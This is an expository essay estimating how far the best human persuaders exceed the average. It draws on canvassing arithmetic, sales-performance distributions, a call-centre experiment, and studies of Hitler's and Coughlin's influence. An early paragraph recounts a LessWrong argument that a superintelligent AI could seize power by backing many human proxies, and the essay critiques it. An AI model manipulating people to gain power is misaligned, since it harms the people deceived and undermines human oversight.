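# How far the best human persuaders exceed the average persuader

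## How persuasive skill is measured, and how luck imitates it

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by communicating with them. Some canvassers, salespeople, lawyers and fundraisers are clearly better at it than others, but people disagree about how much better. The best may be only a little above average or many times as effective as an ordinary person, and the records people usually cite, such as sales totals and election victories, are not enough to tell which.

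Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it as a warning. Altman did not say how to measure superhuman persuasion. A workable definition is an effect larger than the best human achieves on the same task, with the size of the gap stated. On that definition, the prediction means little until we know how persuasive the best human is. If the best human is only slightly more persuasive than the average one, an AI could be superhuman and still change few minds.

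Those who expect very strong AI persuasion often argue from history. The LessWrong essay *slightly super persuasion will do* recounts a conversation with a friend who held that societies adapt and push back against anyone seeking power. The essayist answered that some historical figures had become powerful anyway, and that a superintelligent AI could do what a human had done. An obvious objection is that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte were lucky in their times. The essay replies that such people had unusually explicit ambitions and pursued them ingeniously, and that an AI could in any case back many human proxies and increase its support for those who made progress. This second reply concedes much of the objection, because success that comes from backing many proxies is evidence that many attempts help, but not evidence of how strongly one speaker can move one listener.

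### Three meanings of "best"

The persuader is the person or system trying to change someone's mind, and the persuadee is the person they are trying to persuade. The *persuasive effect* is the change in attitude or behaviour that the persuader causes, measured against a comparison group that nobody tried to persuade. The unit here is the percentage point (pp), which is one point on a 0–100 scale or one person in a hundred. For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral instead, and the effect was the difference between the two groups' later ratings.

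When people talk about great persuaders, they usually mean instead those with the most total results or the highest success rate. For example, three imaginary canvassers might be collecting signatures for a petition.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Persuadees who would have signed anyway | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Persuadees who signed | 65% | 20% | 12% |
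| Total signatures | 65 | 20 | 120 |
| Persuasive effect | 5 pp | 10 pp | 2 pp |

Cara has the most signatures, Ann has the highest success rate, and Ben has the largest effect. An employer would probably promote Cara or Ann. Cara causes more signatures than the other two (20, against 5 for Ann and 10 for Ben), but only because she works ten times as long.

Economists also use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of biased news media and voting. It is the share of people who act because of a message, among those who would not have acted without it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) notes that this definition excludes "preaching to the converted". *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) calls the persuasion rate the forward rate and adds a backward rate, the share of observed successes that the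 message caused. Assuming no conversation put anybody off signing, Ann persuaded 5 of the 40 people who would not have signed anyway, a forward rate of 12.5%. Ben persuaded 10 of 90, or 11.1%, so Ann is slightly ahead on this measure. Ben's backward rate is much higher, because he caused half of his signatures and Ann caused one in thirteen of hers.

If all three canvassers had the same audience, all these rates would rank them the same way, but the ratios between canvassers would still depend on the rate used. Suppose two canvassers work the same district and get signatures from 12% and 14% of the people they meet. The second looks about a sixth better. But if 10% would have signed anyway, their effects are 2 and 4 percentage points, and the second is twice as good. A claim that someone is "ten times" as persuasive as someone else therefore requires a comparison group.

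### A hundred equal canvassers

If a hundred equally skilled canvassers each hold 20 conversations, and each conversation has a 10% chance of success, the average canvasser will get 2 successes. Each has about a 1.1% chance of getting 6 or more, so about one of the hundred will do at least three times as well as the average. Around twelve will get none. A manager reading the results would wrongly conclude that one canvasser was a star and a dozen were failures.

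The manager's mistake has a numerical remedy. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. When each canvasser has *n* conversations with success probability *p*, luck alone gives the observed success rates a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045, a standard deviation of 6.7 pp. Statisticians call this the sampling variance. Because luck and skill add up, the part due to skill is whatever remains:

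**true variance = observed variance − average sampling variance**

The square root of the true variance is the *between-persuader standard deviation*, which measures how widely persuaders' true effects vary around their average, with luck removed. For the hundred equal canvassers, the subtraction correctly gives roughly zero.

Suppose instead that the canvassers' true success rates differ, with a standard deviation of 3 pp around the same 10%. A canvasser one standard deviation above the mean now succeeds with 13% of people and a canvasser one below with 7%, nearly a twofold difference. Yet the observed standard deviation rises only from 6.7 to 7.3 pp. In a group of a hundred, luck moves that figure by about half a point from one trial to the next, so 20 conversations each would hardly show whether the canvassers really differ. Hull and Kolesár (2026) point out in *Shrink Responsibly* that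 the subtraction can even give a negative result. A finding of "no detectable spread" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that persuaders are all alike.

Hull and Kolesár apply the same subtraction to estimates of how much each school raises its pupils' test scores. In the elementary schools of one North Carolina district, the raw estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 (in units of the spread of pupils' scores), which fell to 0.109 after the noise was removed. The correction was modest because most schools had many pupils. Persuaders usually try to persuade far fewer people, and their outcomes are often just yes or no, so more of the raw spread is noise.

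### When a small share of the variance matters

Researchers often report how much the persuader matters as a *variance share*, the share of variation in outcomes explained by who did the persuading. This number is easy to misread. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variation in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in batting skill. With a mean batting average of .270 and a standard deviation of .025, skill contributes a variance of 0.000625 out of a total of about 0.197, or roughly a third of 1%. The Yale psychologists who answered Abelson's questionnaire gave a median guess of 25%.

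The arithmetic is correct. A .320 hitter gets about 45% more hits than a .220 hitter, but both usually fail, so knowing who is at bat doesn't help much in predicting a single at-bat. Over a season the differences add up. James Hanley, a biostatistician who drafted a reply in 1986, thought there was less of a paradox than Abelson supposed, since any single yes-or-no outcome is inherently hard to predict.

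The unequal canvassers fit the same pattern. Differences between them explain about 1% of the variance in the outcome of a single conversation, 17% of the variance in success rates over 20 conversations, and 67% over 200, even though their skills are the same in all three cases. The share of variance therefore doesn't show by itself how much persuaders differ in skill. The between-persuader standard deviation is better for comparing studies because it doesn't change with the number of conversations in this way.

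### Shrinkage, and what it does to real giants

What should one believe about the canvasser with 6 successes in 20? The raw rate is 30%. *Shrinkage* means pulling each persuader's noisy estimate towards the group average, and pulling harder when there is less data on that person. The usual formula multiplies the person's distance from the average by

**true variance / (true variance + that person's sampling variance)**

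In the group with a true standard deviation of 3 pp, the multiplier for 20 conversations is 0.17, so the star's 20-point lead shrinks to about 3.4 points and the best estimate of their true rate is 13.4%. With 200 conversations, the multiplier would be about two thirds. Among equally skilled canvassers, the multiplier is zero and the best estimate for everyone is 10%.

Hull and Kolesár warn that shrunken estimates vary less than the true values. In the elementary schools, the shrunken estimates had a standard deviation of 0.097, compared with 0.109 for the true values and 0.121 for the raw estimates. Anyone who estimates the range of human skill from shrunken scores will therefore understate it.

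The other warning is that shrinkage, though it improves the estimates on average, makes them worse for the few people who really are far from the mean. By Hull and Kolesár's formula, the raw estimate would be better for a canvasser in the example whose true rate was above about 18%. If true rates follow a bell curve, fewer than one canvasser in two hundred is that good, but the dispute is about those people.

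The estimated gap between the best persuaders and the average therefore depends heavily on whether skill follows a bell curve. Under a bell curve with the canvassers' mean and spread, the best of a hundred would have a true success rate of about 17.5%, and the best of a million only about 25%. In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, extreme performers are far more common and further from the average than under a bell curve. In the textbook example, the Pareto distribution, the highest value grows by the same factor each time the group grows tenfold. Totals can have a heavy tail even when skill does not, because the effects of hours, territory and luck can multiply one another.

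A standard deviation alone cannot rule out very rare, exceptionally good persuaders. If one person in ten thousand had an effect 40 pp above everybody else's, and everybody else were equally persuasive, the between-persuader standard deviation would be only 0.4 pp. A study of 300 persuaders would have about a 3% chance of including such a person. Controlled studies of a few hundred people can show that large differences are uncommon, but to measure a one-in-a-million persuader, someone has to find the candidates and test them.

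### The second measurement

Researchers can test a candidate by measuring them again. An extreme result usually contains extreme luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean. *Implementation Science Workshop* describes it in patients who use exceptional amounts of health care. Their use tends to drop the following year, which can make any programme that enrolled them look effective. When the first measurement is pure chance, the next results should fall all the way back to the average. *Regressive research*, an article on experiments about unconscious mental processes, illustrates this with imaginary researchers who sort participants using a test no better than a coin toss, and so end up with an average group.

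Among the equally skilled canvassers, the one with 6 successes can expect 2 from the next 20 conversations. In the unequal group, a canvasser with 6 successes can expect about 2.7. Both forecasts are far below 6, but across many canvassers, real skill shows up as last round's leaders keeping some of their lead.

The second measurement has to be independent of the first, and outside the laboratory it seldom is. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe how early luck can bring more luck. They cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45, and the acts with the best prospects were those that had peaked between 22 and 30. Liu and Tsay favour the explanation that word of mouth had multiplied the luck of the biggest hits. A persuader benefits from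 the same mechanism when an early win brings warmer introductions or listeners who are already impressed, so a second success may come from the reputation that the first one created.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem when they looked for talented amateurs. They ran a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 persuasive conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth into the main experiment and measured their skill again in new conversations. The tournament scores alone would have overstated the winners' skill, because they had won partly by luck.

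Selection can also make differences in skill look smaller than they are. Liu and Tsay describe a model by the organisation theorist James March in which each round of promotion removes the least able, so the survivors are all very good and differ little from one another. A comparison among champions can therefore find almost no spread even if the general population varies widely. A study of how far the best exceed the average needs to include average people.

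### What else passes for skill

Luck affects results less as conversations accumulate, but other advantages that look like skill do not shrink with more data. A salesperson with the richest territory will lead the sales rankings every year, and measuring again in the same territory will show the same lead. Each of these advantages has to be corrected for separately.

| What imitates skill | What removes it |
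|---|---|
| An easier audience | Assigning persuadees to persuaders by chance |
| People who would have agreed anyway | A comparison group that nobody tried to persuade |
| More hours or more contacts | Measuring the effect per conversation |
| A better product or cause | Giving everyone the same thing to argue for |
| A better script | Giving everyone the same script |
| An established reputation | Persuadees who do not know the persuader |
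| Luck | Many conversations, the variance correction, a fresh measurement |

Uneven audiences can reverse a difference between persuaders, not just exaggerate it. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give an example from Canadian family sizes in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But in Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 against 1.95), because most of them lived in Quebec, where families were smaller. Similarly, a canvasser could beat a colleague in both friendly and hostile districts and still have a lower overall success rate because she worked mostly in the hostile ones.

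Random assignment solves that problem but not several others. If an office assigns leads by lottery but one salesperson has a better product, the product's advantage still counts as skill. Differences in script are harder to classify, because finding the right words is arguably most of what a good persuader does. A study with a fixed script measures delivery, while one that lets persuaders say what they like also measures their ability to decide what to say, so the second could find a wider spread without contradicting the first.

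Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment removes most of the items in the table. Software randomly matched persuadees to the different kinds of persuader as they arrived, all persuaders argued for positions from the same list of ten, the two parties were strangers, and a control chat supplied the baseline. Persuaders chose their own words. These controls also remove things that successful persuaders rely on in real life. The researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better than the people they tested, and that a persuader whom the audience already knows and trusts may have an advantage that a stranger in a text chat can't show.

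## What sales records show about top performers

Sales records reflect much that a controlled experiment leaves out, such as the seller's experience, reputation and contacts. They are also plentiful, because employers track orders and revenue and often base pay on them. The records tend to show a few people selling far more than everyone else. Since 2012, psychologists who study work have argued about whether most jobs have such stars, and much of the argument is about the shape of the distribution of performance across workers.

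### The bell curve and its challengers

For decades most of these psychologists assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, and some changed their data to fit it. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) describes the usual advice about an employee who makes a disproportionate share of a firm's sales, which is to drop that person from the data or adjust the figure to something more "reasonable", such as three standard deviations from the mean. Either change hides how far the best salespeople exceed the average.

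O'Boyle and Aguinis compared how well a bell curve and the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution fit the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. In a Pareto distribution, the share of people above a given level falls by the same factor each time the level doubles. The Pareto distribution fitted better in all 54 academic fields. Its average chi-square statistic, which is higher when the fit is worse, was about 24,000, against about 44 trillion for the bell curve. In a 2014 follow-up, *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, Aguinis and O'Boyle argued that changes in the nature of work had allowed a few people to contribute a disproportionate share of output.

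A misfit of 44 trillion is strong evidence against the bell curve but not much evidence for the Pareto distribution, which was compared only with the bell curve. The researchers in the samples had also all published at least one article in a leading journal of their field, so the samples left out everyone who had tried and failed. None of the samples consisted of salespeople. O'Boyle and Aguinis cited a 1974 argument that a small group of experts dominates the selling of cars, insurance and shares, but they did not test it.

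Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme departures from the bell curve might come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured performance. They listed seven criteria that a measure must meet before anyone can draw conclusions about the distribution, including that it reflect behaviour and combine many behaviours. Adam Beatty later explained the reasoning in an article for the research organisation HumRRO. He blamed unequal territories, luck and the choice of what to count, since a measure based only on rare events, such as awards or newly signed clients, is bound to show some stars.

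The two sides disagreed partly because they defined performance differently. Beck and colleagues did not deny that the 2012 data were far from a bell curve, but they defined performance as what people do, whereas O'Boyle and Aguinis defined it as what people produce. Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found a similar division in another set of data, where managers' ratings fitted a bell curve best and objective measures fitted an exponential one. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because some employers tell supervisors to grade on a curve, which produces a bell curve however performance is actually distributed.

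Neither definition quite suits persuasion, because neither a rating of behaviour nor a sales total measures a seller's effect on each persuadee.

### The sellers in the data

Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, ran a better test, comparing seven distribution shapes against each other on 229 samples. In 171 samples, or 75%, the shape that fit best had an exponential tail. In an exponential distribution, the share of people above a given level of performance falls by the same factor with every equal step up, so extreme performers become scarce much sooner than under a power law. Most of the 171 samples followed a power law with a cutoff, which starts out like a power law and then drops away exponentially. A pure power law fit best in only five samples and a bell curve in eleven. Aguinis thus helped overturn the conclusion that he and O'Boyle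 had reached five years earlier.

Most of the 229 samples again came from research, entertainment, politics and sport. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) had assembled them in *Cumulative Advantage*, which lists what each sample measured. The politicians must at least persuade voters, but their output is measured in years served in a legislature. Only eight samples record what somebody sold or raised.

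| Sellers | Measure | Shape chosen by Joo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | Sales in one month | Bell curve |
| Bank tellers | Sales in a second month | Bell curve |
| Retail sales associates | Sales in one month | Bell curve |
| Call-centre staff | Revenue per hour over three months | Power law with cutoff |
| Call-centre staff | Total revenue over three months | Power law with cutoff |
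| Call-centre staff | Number of sales over seven weeks | Exponential |
| Call-centre staff | Revenue over seven weeks | Power law with cutoff |
| Fundraising callers | Revenue over two weeks | Power law with cutoff |

The seller samples are small compared with others in the collection. One call centre had 219 employees, while the sample of agricultural researchers had 25,006 people. Partly for that reason, the data often could not show which of the seven candidate curves fit best, so Joo and colleagues used two tie-breaks. The first was to choose the curve with fewer adjustable parameters, and the second was to choose the curve that can take on fewer shapes. Statistical fit alone settled only two of the eight seller samples. Without the second tie-break, the share of all 229 samples classed as having exponential tails drops from 75% to 32%, and 58% have no single best curve. Joo and colleagues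 defend the second tie-break with tests on simulated data, where they identified the correct curve 91% of the time with it and 58% without it. Real sales data, however, may not follow any of the seven curves exactly.

Two conclusions about sellers do not depend on the tie-breaks. Neither rule can eliminate a pure power law or a bell curve, so the power law must have fit worse than a rival curve in all eight samples, and the bell curve must have done so in the five call-centre and fundraising samples. There is still doubt about more flexible curves, chiefly the lognormal, a lopsided curve that arises when many independent factors multiply one another. The second rule always rejects the lognormal in a tie, which is a problem because sales totals are a product of several factors.

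### The best of a hundred sellers

The top seller's expected lead depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a company employs either a hundred sellers or ten thousand, and average sales are 1.

| Distribution of sales | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 | Share sold by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 30% of the mean | 1.75 | 2.2 | 15% |
| Exponential | 5.2 | 9.8 | 33% |
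| Pareto, exponent 2 | 9 | 89 | 32% |

Under a bell curve, the best of a hundred salespeople is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3 times the mean, that is 1 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.75 times the average. In an exponential distribution, the gap between first and second place averages one full mean, the next gap half a mean, the next a third, and so on. The expected best is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 times the average. In the Pareto example, an exponent of 2 means that doubling the sales level leaves a quarter as many people above it. The expected best of a hundred is about √(π × 100), or 17.7, times the lowest possible value, and the mean is twice that lowest value, so the leader is expected to sell about 9 times the average.

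The first two rows differ because their distributions have different spreads as well as different shapes. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the best of a hundred sellers at 3.5 times the average, but it would also give about 16% of sellers negative sales.

The last column shows that a popular kind of evidence, such as a manager's report that a tenth of the team brings in a third of the sales, fits an exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution equally well. The two distributions differ mainly in how far ahead the top one or two people are, and a single company has only one or two such people to look at.

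Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, expressed the standard deviation of output as a percentage of the mean. In non-sales jobs, it was about 19% for low-complexity work, 32% for medium and 48% for high. If output followed a bell curve, the best of a hundred workers would produce roughly 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2 times the average, respectively. The spread was considerably larger in sales jobs. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% already gives about one worker in fifty a negative output, so a much wider spread requires a lopsided distribution.

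### How a modest edge becomes a large total

A seller's revenue equals hours worked times customers met per hour times the share who buy times the average order. A seller who is 40% above average on each of the four brings in 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or 3.8 times the average revenue. Only the share who buy depends mainly on persuasion. Order size depends partly on it, since a good seller can talk people into the premium package, but rich customers also spend more.

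Few sellers lead on everything, so a more realistic example lets the four factors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. If each factor is lognormal, revenue has a standard deviation of 64% of its mean, more than twice that of any factor. The top earner among a hundred sellers can again expect about 3.8 times the average revenue, but a closing rate only about 1.4 times the average. The top earner would usually not be the company's best closer, whose rate would be about twice the average.

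The factors are unlikely to be independent in a real company. If managers give the best leads to whoever sold most last quarter, an early difference in sales grows. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and Aguinis and colleagues compare it to compound interest. In their clearest sales example, a travel agent spends far more time and effort winning a new client than booking another trip for an existing client, so an established agent can make many more bookings than a beginner who is just as persuasive. The two agents' results would be much closer if the agency counted new clients instead of bookings.

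They also describe a stockbroker who needs half an hour to make a sale and another half hour to write it up, and so can make at most eight sales in an eight-hour day. An assistant who does the paperwork would raise that limit to sixteen without making the broker any more persuasive. Time limits revenue less strictly than it limits the number of sales, because a $1,000 sale may take no longer than a $100 one. Among the 219 call-centre employees, calls per hour formed roughly a bell curve, while revenue per hour had a much longer tail.

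Aguinis and colleagues tested the idea by having coders rate the 229 samples. Tails were heavier where past success makes further success easier, and where a few people can take resources from the rest. But each feature's correlation with tail weight was only about 0.3, so each accounts for at most a tenth of the variation between samples. Because the collection includes so few sellers, the result is weak evidence of how strongly advantage accumulates in sales.

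Joo and colleagues used the same data to argue for a different cause. They concluded that people differ mainly in the steady rate at which they add to their totals, and that feedback from past success is weak or short-lived. They reasoned that strong feedback should make lognormal curves common, yet only 13 of the 229 samples were lognormal. The second tie-break weakens this argument because it makes samples less likely to be classified as lognormal. Even if they are right, a steady rate need not reflect skill, since a salesperson with a rich territory also sells more every month.

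### A call centre that shares out its customers by chance

Many of these advantages disappear when a company distributes customers at random and measures revenue per customer. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) describes one such company. Its agents sold television, phone and internet services to callers from across the United States, and the company assigned each call at random to an available agent. Agents within a division therefore faced the same mix of callers. The company's main measure was revenue per call, so working longer hours or taking more calls gave an agent no advantage.

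Even so, after a correction for sampling noise, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more per call than one at the 25th. That difference is worth a good deal of money to the company, but it is much smaller than an exponential distribution would produce. Under that distribution, the agent at the 75th percentile would bring in 4.8 times as much as the one at the 25th.

The 48% gap between agents at the 25th and 75th percentiles implies different figures for the very best agents, depending on how revenue per call is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 29% of the mean, and the best of a hundred agents would earn about 1.7 times the average per call. A lognormal curve with the same quartiles gives about 2.0 times the average, and a Pareto curve about 4.7. The Pareto figure seems unlikely because the pure power law fit the other samples of sellers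 so badly, but the two percentiles alone cannot rule it out.

Revenue per call doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because some callers would have bought from anyone who answered, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. If a clerk who only took orders would bring in $8 per call (an invented figure), agents who bring in $10 and $14.80 add $2 and $6.80, which makes the stronger agent more than three times as effective. The 48% gap in revenue could therefore understate the gap in persuasion. Divisions also sold different bundles, so only comparisons within a division are fair.

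### How much of the edge sellers can teach

When Sandvik and colleagues looked into why some agents did better than others, managers and agents mentioned knowledge of sales techniques. The most successful agents knew when and how to ask what a customer needed, which products to bundle, which extras to add, and what else to offer a caller who did not qualify for a promotion. If this knowledge explains the difference, weaker agents should improve when they learn what the stronger ones know.

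In the summer of 2017 the researchers ran an experiment with 653 agents in two offices. They assigned each sales manager's whole team to one of four groups and paired each agent with a random partner from the same group for four weeks. In the first group, partners met early in the week and filled in worksheets about their difficulties and each other's advice. Those who completed the worksheets could talk again over a free lunch. The second group had no meetings but could earn rewards for raising the pair's joint revenue per call. The third had both the meetings and the rewards. The fourth was a control group with neither, though the company publicly displayed each pair's joint results. Another 83 agents, in an office 600 miles away, did not know about the experiment and served as a second control group.

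The meetings raised revenue per call by 24% during the four weeks, and rewards alone raised it by 13%. Adding rewards to meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents in the two groups with meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more than the control group, while the effect of rewards alone had vanished. This suggests that agents worked harder for the rewards and learned from the meetings. In the later journal version, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues report average gains of more than 15% from the meetings, again lasting at least 20 weeks.

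Other details support the explanation. Weak agents with strong partners gained the most. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle, handle a failed credit check or offer a discount selectively, while others recorded only encouragement along the lines of "be confident". Agents whose worksheets contained specific advice had the largest lasting gains. One agent told the researchers that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from asking colleagues for help, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the best sellers in the company.

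A rough calculation shows how much of the edge was teachable. An agent at the 25th percentile would have to improve by 48% to match one at the 75th. The average gain from the meetings was half of that during the experiment and about two fifths of it twenty weeks later. Using the journal version's figure of 15%, it would be a little under a third. These fractions are only approximate because they compare an average gain with a gap between two particular percentiles. They probably understate what the weakest agents could learn from the strongest, since those pairs improved most. Still, a few conversations over four weeks closed a substantial part of the gap, which would be surprising if top sellers owed most of their lead to charm or other inborn gifts.

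However, the knowledge that agents passed to each other was quite specific. Knowing how to get around a failed credit check helps an agent sell internet service to someone who wants it, but it would not help a canvasser or a trial lawyer. Some of a top seller's edge is therefore expertise in a particular product and sales process, which might not carry over to a different job.

The spread between agents also narrowed in the groups that held meetings, mostly because the weakest sellers improved. Agents who had been above the median kept their sales steady when paired with a weaker colleague and improved when paired with another strong agent, so even the better half of the sales force had been selling less per call than it could.

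## What is known about famous orators and mass leaders

The call-centre agents worked on one caller at a time, and even the best probably earned only about twice the average per call. Famous orators seem to exceed the average by far more. Adolf Hitler's party won less than 3% of the German vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Father Charles Coughlin, an American Catholic priest, drew about 30 million listeners a week to his political radio programme in the 1930s. Most people never change the votes of thirty strangers. If a few speakers have changed the votes of millions, the best human persuaders must exceed the average by a factor of thousands. This is why people mention such speakers when they argue about how persuasive an AI could become.

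Hitler's contemporaries took his oratory seriously. After he gave an inflammatory speech in Munich in February 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, and many other German states followed. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell, and the party did badly in several state elections. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, and the party's vote rose sharply.

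But the Depression also arrived in those years, so measuring the effect of the speeches requires comparing places where Hitler spoke with similar places where he did not.

### Hitler's speeches and the Nazi vote

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, made that comparison across 1,000 German counties. The main difficulty was that the party had planned Hitler's tours. He favoured populous counties, for example, which would have voted differently from rural ones even without a visit. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from the size of its electorate, its previous Nazi vote, its distance from an airfield and several other factors. They paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about equally likely to get a visit, excluding unvisited counties within 10 km of the visited areas because people there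 might have travelled to hear him.

They then compared how much the Nazi vote changed in each group between elections. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any constant difference between the groups and anything that affected both equally, such as national news. The approximate 95% ranges are calculated from the estimates and standard errors that Selb and Munzert give.

| Election | Effect of a visit on the Nazi share of eligible voters | 95% range |
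|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +0.4 pp | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| Presidential runoff, April 1932 | +1.2 pp | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| July 1932 | −2.3 pp | −4.1 to −0.5 |
| November 1932 | +0.2 pp | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| March 1933 | +0.5 pp | −0.9 to +1.9 |

These effects are tiny compared with the party's growth. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi share of eligible voters rose by about 19 percentage points in the matched counties Hitler had not visited and by about 17 points in those he had. The only clear gain from his visits came in the 1932 presidential runoff, which he still lost. The campaign lasted only six days, and Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances while his opponent, President Hindenburg, did not campaign. The estimate of this gain is based on only 26 pairs of counties.

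Without the matching, Hitler's visits appear to have reduced the party's result by 3.8 points in July 1932, probably because he spoke more often in cities, where the party was growing more slowly.

A small effect on a county does not prove a small effect on each listener, though. Suppose that 12,500 people, about Hitler's average audience, hear a speech, and that they all live in a county with 80,000 voters. Half of them already support the party, and the speech converts one in ten of the rest. That adds 625 votes, or 0.8 points, which is within four of the five ranges in the table. If the speech converted half of the listeners who didn't already support the party, the gain would be 3.9 points, which is outside all five. Hitler may therefore have been a good persuader by ordinary standards, but the results make it unlikely that he won over whole crowds, as is popularly believed. Municipal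 data from 1930 give weak evidence of a local effect. The estimate was +2.4 points in municipalities within 5 km of a speech, though this was barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect disappeared at greater distances.

The comparison would also miss any influence that spread evenly across the country. Selb and Munzert doubt there was much, because the party's national newspaper had a low circulation and radio was mostly hostile to Hitler before 1933. In *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found that access to radio reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and 1933, when political news had an anti-Nazi slant. That changed in 1933, after the party took control of radio.

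Other kinds of Nazi campaigning may have worked better than Hitler's appearances. According to *Going Viral* (2025), a study of Hamburg, marches by Nazi supporters raised the party's average vote, although some areas turned against the party after seeing the marches. Selb and Munzert's result is about Hitler's appearances, and marches don't depend on anyone's skill as a speaker.

### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

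Coughlin is a better example for those who believe that a few persuaders far exceed the rest. He praised Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1933 but was attacking him on the air by the 1936 presidential election. Wang (2021) estimated how many votes Roosevelt lost as a result in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*.

Coughlin, too, chose where to broadcast by buying airtime on particular stations, and counties close to a transmitter tend to be more urban than distant ones. But reception also depended on hills, which weaken a radio signal and which Coughlin did not control. Wang calculated each county's signal strength and what it would have been with no terrain in the way. Among counties with the same unobstructed signal, after adjusting for past votes and social conditions, the remaining differences in reception are due largely to the landscape.

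Across 1,978 counties outside the South, an increase of one standard deviation in signal strength cut Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 points. Pairs of neighbouring counties gave estimates between 1.0 and 2.1 points. A stronger signal also brought in more listeners. In a 1938 Gallup poll, the share of people who said they had listened regularly before the election was about 12.1 points higher for each standard deviation of signal. Dividing the lost votes by the extra listeners gives an effect of about 20 points per regular listener. Wang estimated that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without Coughlin, so the persuasion rate is

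**2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) = 28%**

About 28% of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt did not. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said this rate was at the very high end, since most studies of news media have found rates between 6% and 20%.

The figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 8.9 points that implies a range from about 11% to 46%. It also rests on the assumption that every lost vote came from a regular listener. If occasional listeners changed their minds too, whether because of the broadcasts or because friends repeated Coughlin's arguments, the true rate among regular listeners was lower. The poll also asked people to recall their listening habits from a year and a half earlier.

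Wang's list of earlier estimates shows how hard it is to use such rates to rank persuaders.

| Source of persuasion | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Independent Russian television channel, 1999 | 65.4% |
| Pro-government radio in Germany, 1930 | 36.8% |
| Father Coughlin, 1936 | 28.1% |
| Ten weeks of the *Washington Post*, 2005 | 19.5% |
| Fox News, 1996–2000 | 11.6% |
| Nazi radio propaganda, March 1933 | 8.9% |

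Weimar Republic radio broadcasts have a higher persuasion rate than Coughlin's, although their announcers are not remembered as great demagogues. These rates depend on the audience, the choice it is offered and the method of estimation. For Fox News in the 2000 election, another team estimated a rate of 58%, five times the figure in the table.

In a county with an average share of Catholics, Coughlin's broadcasts moved few votes to the candidate he had endorsed, William Lemke of the small Union Party. Almost all the votes that Roosevelt lost went to the Republican, Alf Landon. A one-standard-deviation stronger signal added 2.0 points to Landon's share and only 0.2 to Lemke's. Lemke did better in more Catholic counties, where Coughlin's total effect was also larger. This suggests that some of Coughlin's influence came from his standing as a priest. Nobody else read the same scripts over the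 same stations, so the effect of his voice can't be separated from the effects of his priesthood and his message.

### Charisma as a technique

An experiment can hold the message and the audience constant. In *Just Words?* (2021), Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues hired workers to sort mail and randomly assigned them to conditions. Those who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17% more than those who heard a standard one. Strong financial incentives had a similar effect. In laboratory games where each player could contribute to a common pot, speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19%, although the size of the effect seemed to depend on the social setting.

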